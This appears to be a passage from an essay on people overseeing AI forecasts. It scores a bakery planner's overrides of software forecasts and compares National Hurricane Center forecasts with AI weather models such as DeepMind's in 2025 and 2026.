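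Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people who oversee AI agents and suggest training them to recognise fatigue, but they did not test either idea. Airports already use rotation, commonly moving X-ray screeners to another task after about 20 minutes. If planners alternated between reviewing the software's forecasts and making their own, they would get practice as well as a rest from monitoring.

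### A feedback sheet for overrides

A company could also train its planners by scoring their overrides, an idea from research on sales forecasting. Suppose a planner changed 120 bread forecasts in a quarter and wrote down a reason for each change before knowing the sales. The table shows the mean error in loaves. In the last column, a negative number means the planner's changes reduced the error, and the figure after ± is the 95% margin of error.

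| Reason for the override | Number | Error without override | Error with override | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local event or closure | 20 | 45 | 24 | −21 ± 12 |
| Promotion | 30 | 30 | 33 | +3 ± 7 |
| Weather | 30 | 18 | 21 | +3 ± 4 |
| Hunch | 40 | 15 | 18 | +3 ± 4 |
| All | 120 | 24.5 | 23.5 | −1 ± 3 |

The planner's overrides made almost no difference on average, but those for local events clearly helped. If the planner had made only those 20, the mean error across all 120 forecasts would have been 21 loaves. The 100 overrides made for other reasons took time and probably made the forecasts slightly worse, though the result for each of these reasons could be due to chance. The margins are correct only if the overrides are independent. If ten of the weather overrides came from one hot weekend, the margin for weather should be wider.

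Days when the shop sells out can make an override look better than it was. If the software correctly forecasts demand for 140 loaves but the planner orders only 100, the shop can sell only 100, and the sheet will show an error of 0 for the planner and 40 for the software. The company should leave such days out of the comparison.

The sheet also leaves out every forecast the planner did not change. A planner who noticed 20 local events and missed another 20 would have the same results as one who noticed them all. To find the missed events, someone would have to check a random sample of unchanged forecasts.

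No trial appears to have tested such a sheet among people who use AI forecasts. In Lim and O'Connor's 1995 experiment, people kept making harmful adjustments even while a display showed them the harm. A sheet sorted by reason is more specific, since it shows planners which kinds of override to stop making, but it may not change their habits either.

The sheet also cannot measure how well the planner would forecast alone, because the planner saw the software's figure before each override. To measure this, the company would need to record forecasts that the planner made before seeing it. At 15 a week, it would have 195 such forecasts each quarter. If their mean error rose from 30 loaves to 36 over a year while the software's error on the same products stayed the same, the planner would probably be losing skill and need more practice.

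## A test case: hurricane forecasters and AI models in 2025 and 2026

Hurricane forecasters are experienced, they use AI forecasts, and they find out within days how accurate those forecasts were. The US National Hurricane Center, which covers the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, publishes its own errors after each season alongside those of the models it consulted. In 2025 it used AI weather models in its live forecasts for the first time, and one of them, from Google DeepMind, predicted storms' paths more accurately than the centre did at most lead times.

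### How the centre makes a forecast

The *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the forecasters' routine. Every six hours, they predict a storm's position and wind strength at eight points in time over the next five days. A forecast based on conditions at noon (UTC) goes out at 3 p.m., but the main American physics-based model, the GFS, doesn't finish its noon run until about 4 p.m. Forecasters therefore use its 6 a.m. run, which software shifts to match the storm's actual position at noon.

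They also consult *consensus* models, which combine the forecasts of other models. The simplest ones average those forecasts. One called HCCA weights each model by its past performance and is designed to correct that model's usual bias. The forecaster compares all this guidance with observations and settles on one track and one set of wind speeds.

The centre measures *track* error as the distance between the forecast and actual positions, and *intensity* error as the difference in maximum wind speed. Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so it also compares each error with that of a simple baseline. For track, the baseline uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the habits of past storms:

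skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For Atlantic storms in 2025, the baseline's average track error two days ahead was 190.6 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 km). The official forecast's error was 53.4 nautical miles, which is 72% smaller, so its skill was 72%, where a forecast that only matched the baseline would have a skill of zero.

### Learned and physical models

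Physics-based and learned models both start from a snapshot of the current atmosphere, but solving the physical equations takes hours on a supercomputer. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) describe the European Centre's learned model, AIFS, in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*. They first trained it on weather from 1979 to 2022. The model uses the weather now and six hours ago to forecast the next six hours, then uses that forecast to predict the six hours after that. Forty such steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes about two and a half minutes on one chip.

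This method does not guarantee that the forecast obeys the laws of physics. An earlier version of AIFS often forecast negative rainfall until the developers added a final step that sets negative values to zero. Martin and Lin (2026) interviewed 18 forecasters and meteorologists for *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology*. They argue that breaches of physical laws have made AI weather models harder to adopt in other fields, such as water management and insurance.

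A learned model can also forecast storms that are too weak. Suppose a hurricane with winds of 100 knots is equally likely to pass over island A or island B, and the other island will be calm. A forecast of 100 knots for A and 0 for B is either perfect or wrong by 100 knots in both places, so its expected squared error is (0 + 20,000) / 2, or 10,000. A forecast of 50 knots for both islands always has a squared error of 2,500 + 2,500, or 5,000. Training a model to minimise squared error therefore favours the second forecast, although 50 knots is below hurricane strength and neither island will have 50-knot winds.

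DeepMind's developers reduced this problem by also training their model on historical records of hurricanes' positions and wind speeds, according to *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), an article from the Florida television station Local 10. The model still takes its starting snapshot from the European Centre's physics-based system, so a mistake in the snapshot could lead to wrong forecasts from both kinds of model.

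### What forecasters wanted before trusting AI

Researchers had asked weather forecasters about AI before any of these models were in use. In *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters between October 2021 and May 2022. Each forecaster looked at a prototype AI product that predicted either severe hail or the type of thunderstorm to expect. They rated its trustworthiness from 0 to 10, read about how it worked and how accurate it had been, and rated it again.

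The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9. Information about the product's past accuracy increased trust for 14 of the 16, and information about its developers for 11. In a survey before the interviews, at least half said it was essential to know how a product fails, both while learning to use it and when forecasting with it.

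Some forecasters wanted to use a product, not just read about it, before they trusted it. One raised their rating from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience before trusting the product further, and another wanted to use a new product in several cases first. Many said they already had more information than they could look at during severe weather, so a new product had to be useful enough to justify the time spent on it. Each forecaster saw only one prototype, so the study can't show whether they would have trusted a poor one less.

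In *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML*, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024) added 13 interviews about coastal fog, held up to July 2023, bringing the total to 29. None of the interviewees opposed using AI. The researchers didn't tell 12 of the forecasters that the product was AI until the end, and none of the 12 said that learning this lowered their opinion of it. In McKinley and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people made larger adjustments to poor forecasts when they thought the forecasts came from AI. However, the weather forecasters were speaking to researchers who work on AI, and Wirz and colleagues note that people opposed to AI may have declined to take part.

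Some forecasters expected AI to miss extreme events because its training data contain so few, or thought colleagues would rely on it in situations it hadn't been trained for. Others worried that its forecasts would jump around from one run to the next, or that it would take their jobs. A few had mistaken hopes, for instance that an AI model keeps learning from each forecast it makes. Developers usually train a model once and retrain it only occasionally.

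### The 2025 record

The table gives average track errors in nautical miles for the official forecast and for the mean of DeepMind's *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from the same model that shows a range of possible outcomes.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
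| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues understate the difference when they say that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecast from 12 to 72 hours. From 24 to 72 hours, the model's errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the official forecast's. The official forecast's errors over that range were only 5% to 9% below their average for the previous five years. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's lead grew from 6% at 48 hours to 27% at 96 hours.

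In the Atlantic, the official forecast still beat every other model in the comparison at lead times up to 96 hours. Five days ahead, the GFS missed by 362 nautical miles on average, more than twice the official forecast's average error.

The evidence is limited. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because DeepMind's model wasn't yet available. The Atlantic figures at 120 hours come from 59 forecasts of a handful of storms, and forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors, so they provide less evidence than 59 independent forecasts would. A gap of three or four per cent could easily be luck. The larger gaps are less likely to be, because they appeared at several lead times in both oceans.

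In the eastern Pacific, the official intensity forecast was more accurate than DeepMind's at every lead time. In the Atlantic, the two were never more than 1.5 knots apart, and the centre's figures show that DeepMind's was more accurate at three of the eight lead times (36, 48 and 60 hours). Local 10 reports, however, that DeepMind beat the official intensity forecast at most lead times.

The gap between track and intensity performance was much larger for the European Centre's AI model. Across both oceans in 2025, it had smaller track errors than the official forecast but no skill on intensity. Local 10 attributes the poor intensity forecasts to coarse training data and to training that minimises error, which make the model's simulated hurricanes weaken too quickly. The European Centre's physics-based model did no better on intensity in the eastern Pacific, so the problem isn't unique to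 AI.

A forecaster who trusted the European AI model's wind speeds because it had predicted several tracks well would have badly underestimated dangerous storms. In Lee and See's terms, this trust lacks specificity, and a single rating of trust in the model could not show that.

### Hurricane Melissa and the 2026 season

Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, was especially hard to forecast. The GFS repeatedly predicted that it would turn away before reaching the island, and this one storm raised the model's average Atlantic errors by roughly 20% to 30% for forecasts four to seven days ahead. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the AI models settled very early on the likely track and intensity. He also warns against judging a model by one storm and says that traditional models did better on others.

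DeepMind's lead continued in 2026. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, compared the forecasts up to 6 September for the Atlantic and for the eastern and central Pacific. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), DeepMind's track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, and HCCA was better than both.

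The most prominent success came in October with Hurricane Isaias, which hit the Florida panhandle near Destin. Physics-based models had favoured a landfall at least a day later and further west, towards Mississippi or Louisiana. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days in advance. The analysis came from HurriLab, a company that Hogsett founded after leaving the centre, so it may have a commercial interest in the result. But Lowry also gives Franklin's updated figures, which show that DeepMind's track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones in both oceans in mid-October.

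These figures are preliminary and come mostly from the Pacific. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists 10 named storms in the Atlantic, of which only Isaias became a hurricane. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes in the eastern Pacific. DeepMind had already done best there in 2025, so the 30% may be a poor guide to five-day forecasts in the Atlantic. The centre published its 2025 verification in March 2026, so an official comparison for 2026 is probably months away.

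### Is the official forecast still the best?

In the Q&A, published after the 2025 season, Hogsett urged people to focus on the official forecast because it was the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". But DeepMind's model predicted track more accurately than the official forecast at seven of eight lead times in the Atlantic and six of eight in the eastern Pacific, according to the centre's own figures.

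The statement was true until recently. From 2023 to 2025, the best individual model for Atlantic tracks was the European Centre's physics-based one, and its skill was about five percentage points lower than the official forecast's at most lead times. DeepMind's model was too new to be in that comparison. The mean of an ensemble comes from one system, and the public would probably count it as an individual model, though someone could argue that it isn't one.

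In its summary of the 2026 season, NOAA credits itself with "unparalleled forecasting skill". That claim doesn't fit Franklin's figures on its hurricane track forecasts, but it also covers NOAA's prediction of a strong El Niño months in advance, which those figures don't test.

The agency has good reasons to direct the public to one official forecast, since people deciding whether to evacuate shouldn't have to choose between models. It could give those reasons without claiming to be more accurate than every model. Anyone who compares that claim with the published forecast errors may start to doubt the agency's other statements.

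The centre's forecasters began using DeepMind's model as guidance during the 2025 season, so many of the official forecasts already drew on it. This also means the comparison isn't between people and AI. The forecasters had no earlier season to judge the model by, and forecasts from some AI models often arrived too late to use. Giving a new model limited weight was reasonable in 2025, even though more weight would have produced better track forecasts.

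### What the forecaster adds

Forecasters change their forecasts gradually, while a model's predicted track can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours. If a city starts evacuating on one forecast and the next forecast has the storm going elsewhere, people may ignore later ones. From 2023 to 2025, official Atlantic forecasts four and five days ahead changed less between updates than those from the five models compared, which didn't include DeepMind's.

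DeepMind's model had the smallest overall track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the western islands of Hawaii in September 2026, but its early forecasts jumped around while the official track moved steadily east. Franklin thought that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. However, a forecaster who waits to see whether a shift is real will react late when it is, and Local 10 says that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness. Software could also smooth a jumpy forecast, for example by averaging the last few runs, so steadiness alone is a weak reason to keep a person involved.

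Forecasters have a stronger claim on *rapid intensification*, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The centre scores these forecasts with the critical success index, which ignores the many times when nobody predicted rapid intensification and none occurred:

critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

If forecasters predict 14 episodes, of which 10 happen, and miss another 6, the index is 10 / (10 + 6 + 4), or 0.5. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts had a higher index in both oceans than the models in the comparison, and predicted more of the episodes that happened. DeepMind's model existed for only part of that time. In 2025 its ensemble was the best of the models that give a probability of rapid intensification two to three days ahead, but it performed poorly at shorter range. Forecasters also make serious mistakes, such as underestimating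 how fast Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it hit southern Mexico in June 2025.

Forecasters also have sole authority to issue watches and warnings. The centre issues a hurricane watch about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds and a warning about 36 hours before. An emergency manager can ask forecasters how confident they are and what would change their minds, and the agency has to answer for the result. This accountability is valuable, but it isn't evidence of accuracy. The Q&A says that lives would be at greater risk without experts involved, but nobody has tested this by comparing warnings with and without them.

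### What the public thinks

Members of the public have little chance to compare models, and they seem to prefer the methods they know. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, surveyed more than 6,000 UK adults. Meteorological Technology International reported in August 2026 that about 80% said they would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts, compared with about 40% for potential AI forecasts. About 78% rated physics-based forecasts as accurate, and about 45% said the same of AI.

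Most respondents were judging something they had never knowingly used, because the Met Office doesn't issue forecasts based on AI alone. They had no record to go on, so it was sensible to prefer a familiar forecast. Their preference probably isn't algorithm aversion, because few of them can have seen an AI forecast fail. The low figure for AI may also include many people who were unsure. If so, publishing the errors of both kinds of forecast could narrow the gap.

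Stated confidence may matter less when the forecast comes as an official warning. After a red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, surveys found that 96% of people in the affected area knew about it and 97% of those had acted on it. They were probably responding to the agency and the danger rather than to the choice of model. An agency trusted that much could switch to AI without most people noticing, so it has a particular duty to check the new forecasts first.

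### What the case means for the four views

The track figures support following accurate forecasts more closely. If the centre had published DeepMind's Atlantic tracks unchanged in 2025, its errors one to three days ahead would have been about a sixth smaller. Forecasters couldn't have known this when the season began, but by 2026 they had a full season's results, and DeepMind's tracks were still much more accurate than the centre's. Part of the gap may come from forecasters' efforts to keep their forecasts steady. The rest suggests that they are giving the model too little weight on track.

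Hurricane forecasters show no sign yet of accepting AI forecasts uncritically. They tested the models before relying on them, much as the forecasters interviewed earlier said they would want to. But we can't tell from the official record whether they are losing skill, because an official forecast that draws on a better model will improve even if the person making it gets worse. To find out, forecasters would need to draft their own forecasts before seeing the AI's, as with the bread planner.

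The results give mixed support to the view that people and AI forecast best together. Forecasters with access to DeepMind's model did better than it on intensity in the eastern Pacific but worse on track in both oceans. Adding the official Atlantic track to DeepMind's at 72 hours would help only if the correlation between their errors were below about 0.82, according to the earlier formula for weighting a human forecast. The correlation may well be higher, since forecasters now look at DeepMind's track before drawing their own. HCCA's success on intensity in 2026 shows that combining forecasts can still work, although HCCA combines them with software rather than a forecaster's judgment.

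Rationing suits the centre because its forecasters have three hours to deal with over a dozen models and sometimes several storms. They could accept the best model's track for a storm far out at sea and spend the time saved on storms that are near land or might strengthen quickly. The centre could test this on past seasons by checking how often forecasters' changes improved such tracks.

All of this is easier to learn about hurricanes than about most things people forecast. The centre issued 538 forecasts in 2025, and forecasters could check the first part of each one within about 12 hours. An analyst who sees the outcome of one political forecast a week would need more than ten years to see 538 outcomes. A forecast also doesn't change a storm's course, whereas a low sales forecast can lead a shop to order too little stock, which limits its sales.
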